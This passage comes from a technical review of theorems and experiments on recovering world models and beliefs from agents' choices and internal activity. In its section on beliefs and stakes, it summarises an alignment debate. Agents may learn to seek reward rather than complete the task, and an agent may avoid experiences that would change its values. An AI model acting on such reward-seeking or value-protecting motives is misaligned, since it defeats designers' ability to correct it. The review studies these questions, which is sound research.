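However, these agents were built with a world model, in that they estimated transition probabilities from experience and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without a model would acquire one. The errors probably stopped falling as the goals got deeper because the agents' own estimates were wrong in places, and the method had no other data with which to correct them.

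Many reinforcement learning agents are "model-free", meaning that they learn a policy or a value function without building a world model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues reply that any agent competent at enough deep goals has learned a world model anyway, so designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning one. This conclusion is stronger than what their experiment shows.

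In this report's terms, the theorem shows that the world model is recoverable from behaviour. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, and do not claim that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. They also argue that the agent's internal activity must encode the model, because the policy is a function of that activity. This is true of its activity across all goals taken together, but its activity while it pursues any one goal may encode much less of the model, as with the agent that counted down the alarms it still needed before a repair.

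The method can also miss what an agent knows if the agent has an excellent world model but plans badly with it. Its choices would then not satisfy the theorem's assumption, and a probe might find more than the method does. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for agents whose beliefs may be wrong. If the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it does not match the environment.

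### When the environment changes

In the earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt, the agent's objective stays the same but its environment changes. The agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment. Before the agent decides, somebody may intervene in the environment, for instance by fixing a variable's value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows what changed but has had no chance to practise in the changed environment.

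Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions reveal a complete causal model of everything that affects the payoff. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. The model revealed here includes even variables that the agent never observes. The proof again uses a switching point, which is now the proportion at which the best decision flips when two changes are mixed.

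Exceptions occur only in finely tuned environments. For example, a variable might affect the payoff's spread but not its average, in which case no change to that variable could alter the best decision. If the agent has a small regret, the error in the recovered probabilities is roughly proportional to that regret, and some weak causal links may be undetectable. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions after any of these changes.

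Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who has to judge their risks without experimenting on them. Suppose that half of all patients have an infection, and that fever occurs in 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected ones. Then 20% of patients without fever are infected. On the new ward, everyone has taken a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, half of them are still infected. If fever somehow caused infection, the drug would have cut the rate to 20%. A doctor who treats patients when the chance of infection is above 30% would treat everyone in the first case and nobody in the second. She can't work out which case she is in just from how often fever and infection occur together.

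Richens and colleagues combined the two theorems to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose the state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X influences Y within a single time step. A world model gives the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action, which is all an agent needs to plan for any goal involving them. But in almost every case, the same probabilities could have arisen if Y influenced X. The direction matters only when somebody changes one of the variables from outside, as the drug does with fever. An agent that can cope with every such change has a causal model, which it can also use to find good decisions for a new objective.

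The theorem on changed environments makes two demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. The second assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where an agent acts repeatedly and each action affects the next state. Richens and Everitt expect that later work can remove this assumption. They also warn that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't mean that training will produce one. If the training data are equally consistent with two causal models, as the figures for fever and infection were, the agent can't learn which is right, however much reward is at stake.

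### Different environments with the same values

Many agents learn values as well as a policy, but a world model can't always be recovered from the values for a single goal, because they can reveal very little about where actions lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by a discount factor, say 0.9, so an action's value shows how far from the exit the agent will be after taking it. If several squares are two steps from the exit, the value doesn't show which of them the action leads to.

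Rearranging the maze so that the action leads to a different square at the same distance would therefore leave every value and every best route unchanged. Christopher Grimm and colleagues (2020) studied this ambiguity, which they called value equivalence. It can be useful to designers, because a model that gets the values right may be good enough for planning even if it gets much else wrong. The game-playing program MuZero learns such a model. Grimm and colleagues also showed that the ambiguity disappears if a model must give the right results for a sufficiently rich set of value functions and policies.

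Letcher and colleagues ask whether training an agent on several goals removes the ambiguity. The link between values and world models is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as an average over the states it may lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to state s′. The bracket contains the reward for arriving in s′ plus the discount factor, γ, times the value of being there. Q-learning, a standard training method, uses experience of the environment to adjust the values until the equation holds. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, does the reverse. It keeps the agent's values, policy and rewards fixed and adjusts the transition probabilities until the equation holds.

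For one action in one state, each goal provides one equation, and each possible next state adds one unknown probability. Suppose an action can lead to state A, B or C. For the agent's first goal, A is worth 1, B 0.5 and C 0, and the agent values the action at 0.5. The action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A half the time and C half the time. For a second goal, only B is worth anything, and the agent values the action at 0. This rules out B, so A and C must each have a probability of 0.5.

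If an action's result is certain, there is only one next state to identify, so a single goal is enough, provided that no two states have the same value. Letcher and colleagues prove that this is true for almost every reward function. The maze is an exception because its rewards are all 0 or 1, but adding a small random amount to each square's reward would remove the ambiguity. The table gives the goals that Letcher and colleagues prove sufficient when the agent's values are exact.

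| Environment | Each action has a certain result | Actions have random results |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of states | One goal, for almost any reward function | As many goals as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous states, smooth rewards that peak at the goal | A finite number of goals | Goals that fill some region, if the agent's policy is the same for every goal |
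| Continuous states, reward only within a fixed distance of the goal | Goals that cover the whole space and a margin around it | The same, if the agent's policy is the same for every goal |

Some environments fall between these cases. A robot pushed by wind may end up in any of a few neighbouring squares, but not across the building. If each action has at most N possible results, 2N − 1 goals are enough, or N − 1 if the observer already knows which results are possible. The example with A, B and C had three possible results and took two goals.

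Having values for more policies and discount factors doesn't always make up for having fewer goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that in some environments with four or more states, an observer who knows a single goal's values for every policy and every discount factor still can't uniquely determine the transition probabilities.

### Recovering models from trained agents

Unlike Richens and colleagues, Letcher and colleagues tested model-free agents. In FourRooms, a small grid divided into four rooms, they made the results of the agent's moves increasingly random. One goal was enough to recover an almost perfect world model when each move had only one possible result. It took 4 goals when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when moves could teleport it.

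Another experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints whose fingertip has to reach a target. Its states are continuous, and the reward depended only on whether the fingertip was close enough to the target, so the theory would require goals that cover the whole space. The agents trained on just four goals, all at the same distance from the centre. P-learning still recovered a very accurate model of how the arm moved, including the speeds of the joints, which were not part of the reward. The normalised squared error was about 0.0001.

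The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model and tested them in the real simulation. The new goals were to reach a point twice as far away as any training goal, to put both joints at given angles, and to reach given joint speeds. The policies were close to optimal on all three. The original agent's values therefore contained enough information for tasks it had never trained on.

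Oddly, the values themselves were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, thousands of times that of the recovered model. A possible explanation is that Q-learning pushes each state's value to agree with the values of the states that follow it. Values can agree and still be wrong overall, and P-learning relies only on the agreement.

Four goals are fewer than the theory requires, so some of the accuracy may come from P-learning itself. Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite environments with too few goals, many models fit the values equally well, and which one P-learning finds depends on its starting guess. In Reacher, the recovered model was a smooth function from one state to the next, and this smoothness may have ruled out many wrong models.

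A comparison across agents suggests that much of the information did come from the agents. Letcher and colleagues varied the size of the agents' networks and found that agents that earned more reward also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between performance and accuracy. This result comes from one task, and it doesn't show that the world model caused the better performance. Larger networks may learn more consistent values, which would improve both the agent's performance and the recovered model.

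In another experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained two agents in MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained one to reach certain positions and the other to reach certain speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also shared almost all of their errors, and some of those errors could come from the recovery method, which was the same for both.

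P-learning needs more access than Richens and colleagues' method. It uses the agent's value estimates, which an outsider usually can't see, and it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy. Value estimates are also the only kind of estimate that training checks. The experiments show that an agent can learn accurately where its actions lead by training on values for a few goals, but not that it would learn this if trained only to choose good actions.

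### Competence at only some goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes a single failure rate for every goal up to depth n. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that an imperfect agent can't maintain a single rate as goals get deeper. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 95% as often as the best possible agent would. If it has to achieve that goal 14 times in a row, returning to its starting point each time, its relative success rate falls to 0.95^14, or 49%, and after 45 repetitions it is below 10%. An imperfect agent will therefore exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% once goals are deep enough.

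This weakens the claim of Richens and colleagues that even a very unreliable agent must have an accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at every depth would need one, but by Lu and colleagues' argument, only optimal agents can stay within that rate at every depth. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds at any fixed depth. Lu and colleagues' argument also covers fewer agents, because it applies to those that choose based on the current state and the goal, whereas the agents of Richens and colleagues can use the whole history. Its proof assumes that an agent handles each repetition of a goal just as it would handle the goal on its own.

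Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. Their goals also have two branches, but the agent chooses between getting exactly r successes in m tries and getting exactly r + 1. An optimal agent prefers r when P is below (r + 1)/(m + 1). With 50 tries, these thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into 51 equal intervals, and the value of r at which the agent's choice switches shows which interval contains P. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ < 0.5, the error in the estimate of P is at most 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

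For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 tries, the new bound is 0.044, compared with 0.075 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. But the new bound's second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries grows, so with 500 tries the new bound is 0.032 and the older one is 0.024. The new goals are more informative when the agent is very reliable or the goals are fairly shallow. An imperfect agent can choose wrongly when P is close to the switching point, and with the new goals, more tries don't narrow the range where this can happen. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a switching point of 0.5, the range runs from about 0.474 to 0.526 however many tries there are.

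To certify a transition, the procedure checks whether the agent's choices were good enough, which requires the transition's true probability or a reliable estimate of it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator or recorded data. Their method can therefore audit what an agent knows about an environment that somebody already understands, but it can't be used to learn about an unfamiliar environment from a capable agent. Richens and colleagues hope their own method will make this possible.

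In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the error for certified transitions fell as the goals got deeper, while the error for uncertified ones stayed high. Lu and colleagues then built a maze of 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when its task was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. As in Richens and colleagues' experiment, these agents planned with a built-in world model. The results show that certification can find the reliable parts of such a model, but not whether a model-free agent's knowledge would be patchy in the same way.

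When an agent performs badly, an observer can learn much less from its behaviour about what it knows. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent falls short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who saw only the agent's choices and assumed they were sensible could infer this false model. The agent might believe something similar, or it might have an accurate model but plan badly, and its choices alone would not show which.

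## Theorems for agents with hidden information

The method of Richens and colleagues works because the agent knows which state it is in, so the only unknown is how often an action in that state leads to a particular next state. If the agent can't see the state, its chance of success is an average over the hidden states that fit what it has observed, and very different environments can produce the same average.

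Suppose a repair works on 60% of the machines whose alarm has sounded. It might have a 60% chance of working on each machine, or 60% of the machines might have a fault it always fixes and the rest a fault it never fixes. An agent that gets one attempt per machine should make the same choices in both cases, so nobody could tell from its choices which case is true. Allowing a second attempt would help, because a second attempt after a failure would work 60% of the time in the first case and never in the second. But *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) points out that, whatever the limit on the depth of the goals, environments with different hidden workings can still lead to identical behaviour.

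Classical results by Edward Sondik in 1971 and Leslie Kaelbling and colleagues in 1998 show that the belief state is enough for an agent to make the best choices. This doesn't prove that the agent needs the belief state, since the full list of past readings is also enough and an agent doesn't have to keep that list. To prove that an agent needs part of the belief state, a theorem has to assume a level of performance and show that no agent could reach it without that part.

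### Bets on future observations

Nayebi asks about future observations instead of hidden states. A test is a series of actions and an event that may follow them, such as opening a machine and finding a crack. The agent bets on whether the event will happen, the actions take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet doesn't affect the environment. After any history, each test has some probability that its event will follow its actions. Researchers call the list of these probabilities the predictive state, and the belief state is one way of storing it.

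Suppose the better of two bets wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. If an agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it wins with probability ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as a share of the best possible chance of success, which gives 2mw/(½ + m), or 4mw/(1 + 2m). With a margin of 0.3, the better bet wins 80% of the time. An agent that makes the worse bet 10% of the time wins 74% of the time, so its regret is 0.06/0.8 = 0.075.

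An observer can also use the formula in reverse, to limit how often an agent with a known regret makes the worse bet.

| Margin, m | Chance that the better bet wins | Regret if the agent is always wrong | Largest share of wrong bets at a regret of 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.039 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.182 | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 10% |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.947 | 8% |

An observer can therefore infer a lot from low regret about the agent's confident bets, but almost nothing about bets that are close to 50-50.

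Nayebi assumes only that the average regret over some mix of histories and tests is low. This avoids a problem Lu and colleagues found with assuming a fixed failure rate for every goal, since an imperfect agent can't maintain one as goals get deeper. If half of the bets in the mix have a margin of at least 0.3, an agent with an average regret of 0.075 makes the wrong bet on at most 20% of those. Because the guarantee is an average, the agent could still do very badly on a test that rarely comes up. The mix must also include confident bets in both directions, because if the event were nearly always likely, an agent with no memory could do well by betting on it every time.

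### Histories that memory cannot merge

The main theorem about memory compares pairs of histories that end in the same observation. In the faulty machine example, the sensor is right 80% of the time. The probability of a fault is 0.8 after an alarm, a non-alarm and an alarm, but 0.2 after two non-alarms and an alarm. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases bets on a fault with the same probability, q, in both. It makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, which averages to half the time whatever q is. The worse bet has a regret of 0.75, so the agent's average regret on this pair is 0.375.

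Nayebi proves this for any agent and any such pairs. If merged pairs with opposite bets at a margin of 0.3 came up in 20% of the evaluation, the agent's average regret would be at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. An agent with lower average regret must distinguish more of these pairs.

This theorem comes closer than the classical results to showing that a competent agent needs a belief state, but it requires only part of one. At even odds, the agent can merge a lead of two alarms with a lead of three, because the best bet is the same for both. The theorem restricts what information the memory keeps but not its form, so a count, a probability and a list of raw readings are all acceptable. An agent that keeps its whole history merges nothing, so it meets the condition without computing any belief. This applies to a transformer that has all its past observations in its input, so the theorem doesn't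 establish whether such a network contains a belief.

Another assumption is that the agent's memory depends only on the history and has to work for every test. An agent that knows which test is coming can keep just the information that test requires, like the earlier agent that counted down the alarms it still needed.

Nayebi uses the same argument to show that if the machines come from two factories, and the same readings justify opposite confident bets depending on the factory, the agent's memory has to keep track of the factory. He compares such lasting variables to emotions, which affect behaviour across many tasks, but he makes no claim about experience. The proof shows only that the information must be in memory. He also shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tests, and neither memory makes any distinction that the tests don't require, each memory is a relabelled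 version of the other. That would help in comparing beliefs across agents, but an agent rewarded for outcomes has no incentive to avoid useless distinctions unless storing them reduces its reward.

### From even odds to a probability

A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's bets on many different tests can fail to determine the number. In a version of his example, a lamp turns green with probability r and otherwise red, then stays that colour forever, whatever the agent does. Every test then has a probability of 0, 1 − r, r or 1. If r is above one half, the best bet is always the one that wins if the lamp turns green. An agent that faces r = 0.6 therefore makes the same bets as one that faces r = 0.9, however elaborate the tests. The counting goals of Richens and colleagues did determine the probability in their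 setting, but counting doesn't help here because there is only one random event to count.

Nayebi's remedy is to vary the odds. The agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery that wins with a known probability. With K = 10 lotteries, the chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the probability of a fault is 0.8, the best agent bets on the fault rather than enter any of the eight lotteries with lower chances of winning, and it enters the other two. The observer estimates the probability of a fault as the share of cases in which the agent bet on it, here 8/10.

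If the agent's average regret over these choices is δ, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). The first term matches the result for tickets at random prices, where the buyer's expected loss from a wrong belief was half the belief's squared error. The second term accounts for the gaps between the lotteries.

| Number of lotteries, K | Average regret, δ | Bound on mean squared error | Corresponding typical error |
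|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.1500 | 0.39 |

Going from 10 lotteries to 100 barely improves the bound when the regret is 0.01. The regret in the last row is the same as in the confident-bets example, where it limited wrong bets to 10%, but here the bound is hardly better than what an observer could guarantee by always guessing 0.5. An agent has to be much closer to perfect before its choices are sure to reveal a probability than before they show which of two events it considers more likely.

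The observer has to repeat the method for each history and each test. Nayebi also shows how to recover the rule that updates the probabilities after each new observation, if the rule is linear and the observer can test the agent after a suitable set of histories. He expects this to be practical only in restricted settings, such as a fixed workflow that somebody can reset.

### Goals about states the agent cannot see

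*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the counting goals of Richens and colleagues, which refer to the true state. The paper first allows the agent to choose at random, so the observer looks at which of two branches the agent favours. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the branches would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing from its choices. Random choices also make the estimate less precise. For a transition probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 tries, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to 0.121.

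He then proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. For example, a robot that wanders blindly around a building where it can get from any room to any other will eventually have pushed a certain door 50 times, whether or not it knows this. If its goal is for the door to open on at most 25 of those pushes, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. The robot only needs knowledge for its first choice, when it commits to "at most 25" or "more than 25". To choose well, it has to know how often the door opens, but not where it is.

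Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and names two changes that could make it false. If the agent lost reward for taking too long, wandering would no longer be the best strategy, and the theorem might not hold. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent whose observations were always the same could be optimal without any information about the transitions.

The second change explains an apparent conflict with Nayebi, who holds that good performance under partial observability doesn't reveal the hidden transitions without further assumptions. Nayebi's tests refer only to observations. Outcome rewards are closer to Cifuentes's goals because they can depend on hidden states, as the payment for repairing a machine does. But most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards or sets a time limit, and Cifuentes's proof doesn't cover either case.

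Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for agents that see the state and don't choose at random. The agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures, instead of counting successes. Suppose an optimal agent would rather aim for seven failures in a row than one success, but would rather aim for one success than eight failures. The probability of success must then be between about 0.188 and 0.203. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. The agent still has to be good at a long list of artificial choices.

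### Tests that already ask the question

All of these theorems assume that the agent succeeds at tasks that already test the quantity. This is clearest for Nayebi's choices between a bet and many lotteries, which work as a proper scoring rule, as the tickets at random prices do. A proof that assumes success at these choices can't explain why an agent rewarded only for repaired machines would learn the probability of a fault.

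Nayebi accepts this limit, writing that "necessity is task-relative" and that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. But he also argues that bets are less artificial than they look, because any agent can commit to one of two plans before it acts. The general form of his regret formula covers any choice between two actions with different chances of success. For example, a mechanic who has time to replace the pump or the valve, but not both, is in effect betting on which one is broken. If the readings strongly indicate the pump on some days and the valve on others, a mechanic who usually chooses correctly must remember which part they indicated.

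As with repairs at a fixed cost, such a mechanic needs the exact probability only if the stakes vary. The theorems therefore relate what an agent knows about a quantity to how often, and how precisely, success at its tasks depends on that quantity. Neither Nayebi nor Cifuentes tested trained agents, so their work doesn't show how often ordinary training tasks meet these conditions.

### Beliefs and stakes together

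Even when the stakes vary, an agent's choices may reveal only a combination of what it believes and what it values. Suppose one agent thinks the odds of a fault are 4 to 1 and gives a needless repair twice the weight of a missed fault. A second agent thinks the odds are 2 to 1 and weighs both mistakes equally. Each repairs the machine when the odds of a fault, multiplied by the weight of a missed fault, exceed the weight of a needless repair. The first agent compares 4 with 2 and the second compares 2 with 1, which is the same ratio, so both repair the machine.

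An observer could make needless repairs more expensive until each agent stopped repairing. Both would stop when the expense had doubled. If both then heard another alarm, which multiplies each agent's odds by 4, they would stop when the expense reached eight times its original level. The two agents make the same choices at every price and after every reading, although the first began with a probability of 0.8 and the second with 0.67.

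Economists and statisticians call this state-dependent utility, because a payoff's value depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane analysed the problem in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). The standard ways of deriving a person's probabilities from her choices give a unique answer only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her in every state. A woman who pays a high price for fire insurance may overestimate the risk of fire, or she may expect to need money more after a fire than before it.

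Tickets at random prices don't solve the problem. If the first agent values a unit of reward twice as much when the machine is working as when it has a fault, it will stop buying tickets on a fault once the price reaches 2/3, as the second agent does.

High performance doesn't reveal what an agent believes either. Suppose the true odds are 2 to 1 and the designer's reward treats both mistakes equally. The second agent is right about the odds and shares the designer's priorities. The first is wrong about the odds and has different priorities, but the two errors cancel, so it earns just as much. An observer could recover the true probability of 2/3 from either agent's choices, but she would be wrong to conclude that the first agent believed it. The theorems about competent agents have the same limit, because they start from how well an agent performs and not from its reasons.

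Alex Turner, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a designer does not necessarily know what her agent values just because she wrote its reward. He considers agents trained by policy gradients, a family of methods that directly make rewarded actions more likely. In his example, somebody presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do this, and those are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot could therefore come to value a tidy room without valuing the button press. If an agent's reward always comes from reaching a goal, and the goal is always the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects.

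Several commenters on Turner's essay objected. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that once an agent understands its situation, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by completing the task, so training will favour the first policy. If reward and task matched perfectly, he thought training would produce an agent that valued only the task, but they rarely match perfectly. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about human feedback, where an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly.

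Steve Byrnes replied that an agent might come to value the task early on, while the task and the reward still matched, and later avoid experiences that would change what it values. But he would have softened Turner's claim to say that agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward. Turner had not yet analysed agents that start as pretrained language models, which may already have some concept of reward.

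Christiano's argument applies when an agent loses reward because its values differ from the designer's. Training could then correct the difference. But the first of the two repairing agents loses no reward, so even a very thorough search for the highest reward would give no reason to prefer the second. Training might still favour one of them, for example because a network can represent it more easily.

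### A ticket for Sleeping Beauty

An agent's choices also depend on how it turns beliefs into decisions. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to many philosophers in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and she doesn't remember the first awakening. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because a third of awakenings follow heads if the experiment is repeated many times. An agent without memory is in a similar position if it meets the same observation more often in some episodes than in others.

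Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can pay c for a ticket that pays out 1 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she gains 1 − c on heads and loses 2c on tails, because she buys two tickets. Her average total is ½(1 − c) − ½(2c), or ½ − 3c/2, so to earn the most she should buy whenever c is below 1/3.

Whether this favours the thirders depends on how Beauty makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, she considers only the effects of this purchase. With a credence of 1/3 in heads, she expects to gain ⅓(1 − c) − ⅔c, which is positive when c is below 1/3. Under evidential decision theory, she also treats her choice as evidence of what she does at any other awakening, since she would have the same information then. With a credence of 1/2, she expects to gain ½(1 − c) − ½(2c), which is also positive when c is below 1/3. The thresholds match because the causal thirder counts the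 second awakening in her probabilities, while the evidential halfer counts it in her payoffs. Conitzer (2015) gives this explanation in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, building on a 2010 proof by the philosopher Briggs.

| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Buys below | Average total at a price of 0.25 | Average total at a price of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
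| 1/3 | Causal | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/3 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 | 0.125 | −0.100 |
| 1/3 | Evidential | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |

Training on total winnings would therefore favour buying below 1/3, but it couldn't distinguish the first two rows. A network could also learn the cutoff directly, without having any credence.

The cutoff also depends on how the reward is counted. Suppose only one ticket per experiment counts, and if Beauty buys two, the researchers pick one at random. Always buying then earns ½(1 − c) − ½c on average, so the best cutoff is 1/2. A causal thirder reaches the same cutoff without changing her credence. She knows that on tails her present ticket has only a half chance of counting, so she expects ⅓(1 − c) − ⅓c, which is positive below 1/2. An observer who took the cutoff for her credence would get 1/3 if every ticket counted and 1/2 if only one did.

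More varied games can separate some of these combinations. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) proves that a causal thirder always earns the most in "additive" games, where each choice adds to the total and has no effect on later awakenings. An evidential halfer may earn less. In one of his examples, a fair three-sided coin decides whether Beauty wakes once in a first room, once in a second room, or once in each. At each awakening, Left pays 3 if she wakes only once, and Right pays 2 if she wakes twice. Always choosing Left earns 2 on average, compared with 4/3 for always choosing Right.

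When Beauty wakes in the first room, she gives each remaining possibility a credence of 1/2. If she reasons evidentially, she expects 1.5 from Left but 2 from Right, because she assumes that she would choose Right in the other room too. She therefore chooses Right, which is the worse option. Thirders and most halfers agree about the probabilities here, so the game penalises her way of making decisions, not her credence.

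When choices interact, an agent with a mistaken belief can earn more than one with a correct belief. In another of Conitzer's games, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. A causal reasoner who assumes that her choices at the other two awakenings match each other gains $100 by pressing Right instead of Left now, whether those choices are both Left or both Right. She therefore always presses Right and receives $100, although always pressing Left would have earned her $200.

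Now suppose there is a 1% chance that Beauty is playing a different game, which pays $100 for every press of Left. If she knows this, she still presses Right every time and earns $99 on average. If she wrongly believes the chance is 99%, she presses Left every time and earns $201.

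## Experiments on small networks where the right belief can be calculated

An agent's choices can fit several combinations of beliefs and values, so researchers also look inside trained networks. This is easiest in small artificial tasks, where researchers can calculate the correct probability exactly using Bayes' rule. They train a network without showing it that probability, then test whether a probe can predict it from the network's internal activity.

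The results depend on what each network is scored on during training. Some of these networks are scored on errors in an estimate, others on errors in predicting future reward, and only a few on the results of their own choices. Scoring an estimate rewards its accuracy, but it can still leave out other quantities, such as the estimate's uncertainty.

### Learning an estimate without its uncertainty

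In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained simple networks on nine tasks from perception research. In one task, cue combination, the network must estimate an object's position from two noisy signals. The strength of each signal varies from trial to trial, and stronger signals are more reliable.

Suppose the object's position is 10 according to sight, with a variance of 1, and 14 according to touch, with a variance of 4. The best estimate weights each reading by one divided by its variance, which gives (10 × 1 + 14 × 0.25)/1.25 = 10.8. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8. This mean and variance describe the posterior, the probability distribution over positions given the evidence.

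Training penalised the squared error of the network's estimate. On average, this error equals the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean. As with the Brier score, the network can influence only the second term. Training therefore pushes the estimate towards the posterior mean but does not score the network on the variance.

In four other tasks the network had to choose a category. Orhan and Ma trained it with cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score of the probability the network gives to the correct category. They call this feedback non-probabilistic because the network saw only the correct category, never a probability. But cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities directly and, as expected, the networks' outputs came close to the true probabilities. The variance in the position tasks is a better test of whether a network learns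 something that training doesn't score.

In all nine tasks, the networks came close to the best possible performance. They also performed well on combinations of signal strengths that were not in their training data. One network trained on only 50 examples, in which the two signals were always equally strong, and was then tested on pairs in which one signal could be five times as strong as the other. Its typical error was 10.9% above the lowest possible, and it correctly gave more weight to the stronger signal.

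Orhan and Ma attribute this success partly to how such networks tend to behave outside their training data, and partly to the task, because strengthening both signals equally leaves the best estimate almost unchanged. If both readings in the example were ten times as precise, the best estimate would still be 10.8, but the variance would fall to 0.08. The network therefore needs the relative reliability of the signals, but it can do the task perfectly without the posterior variance.

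Orhan and Ma tested whether the network's hidden layer, the units between its input and its output, carried the variance anyway. They froze the layer and connected it to a larger network that also received a third signal. If the third signal reads 12 with a variance of 0.8, the best estimate is 11.4 when the first two readings left a variance of 0.8, but 10.9 when they left a variance of 0.08. After training on three signals, the larger network did almost as well as possible, although information about the first two could reach it only through the frozen layer.

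This shows that the frozen layer preserved the information needed to calculate the variance. But Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, point out that a layer that only copied its inputs would pass the same test, because the newly trained part of the larger network could calculate the variance from the copy.

Orhan and Ma also looked at how the hidden layer encoded reliability. When the network had to add two positions, stronger signals concentrated activity in fewer hidden units but barely changed the average activity. Signal strength had a correlation of 0.81 with this concentration and 0.09 with average activity. Someone who measured only average activity would have concluded that the layer carried almost no information about reliability.

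### Predicting future reward

Hennig and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which have a memory because their activity at each step depends partly on their activity at the previous step. The tasks come from experiments in which mice smell an odour and receive a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the harder version, no reward follows 10% of the odours. The network receives only the odours and rewards, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and learns to predict future reward. Training reduces the difference between its prediction at each step and the sum of the reward received and its discounted prediction from the next step.

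The correct belief covers 25 hidden states, which represent how far a trial has progressed. In the harder version, the probability that no reward is coming starts at 0.1 when the odour appears. If no reward arrives, the probability rises to about 0.2 after 2 seconds and about 0.7 after 2.6 seconds, then reaches 1 once the last possible reward time has passed.

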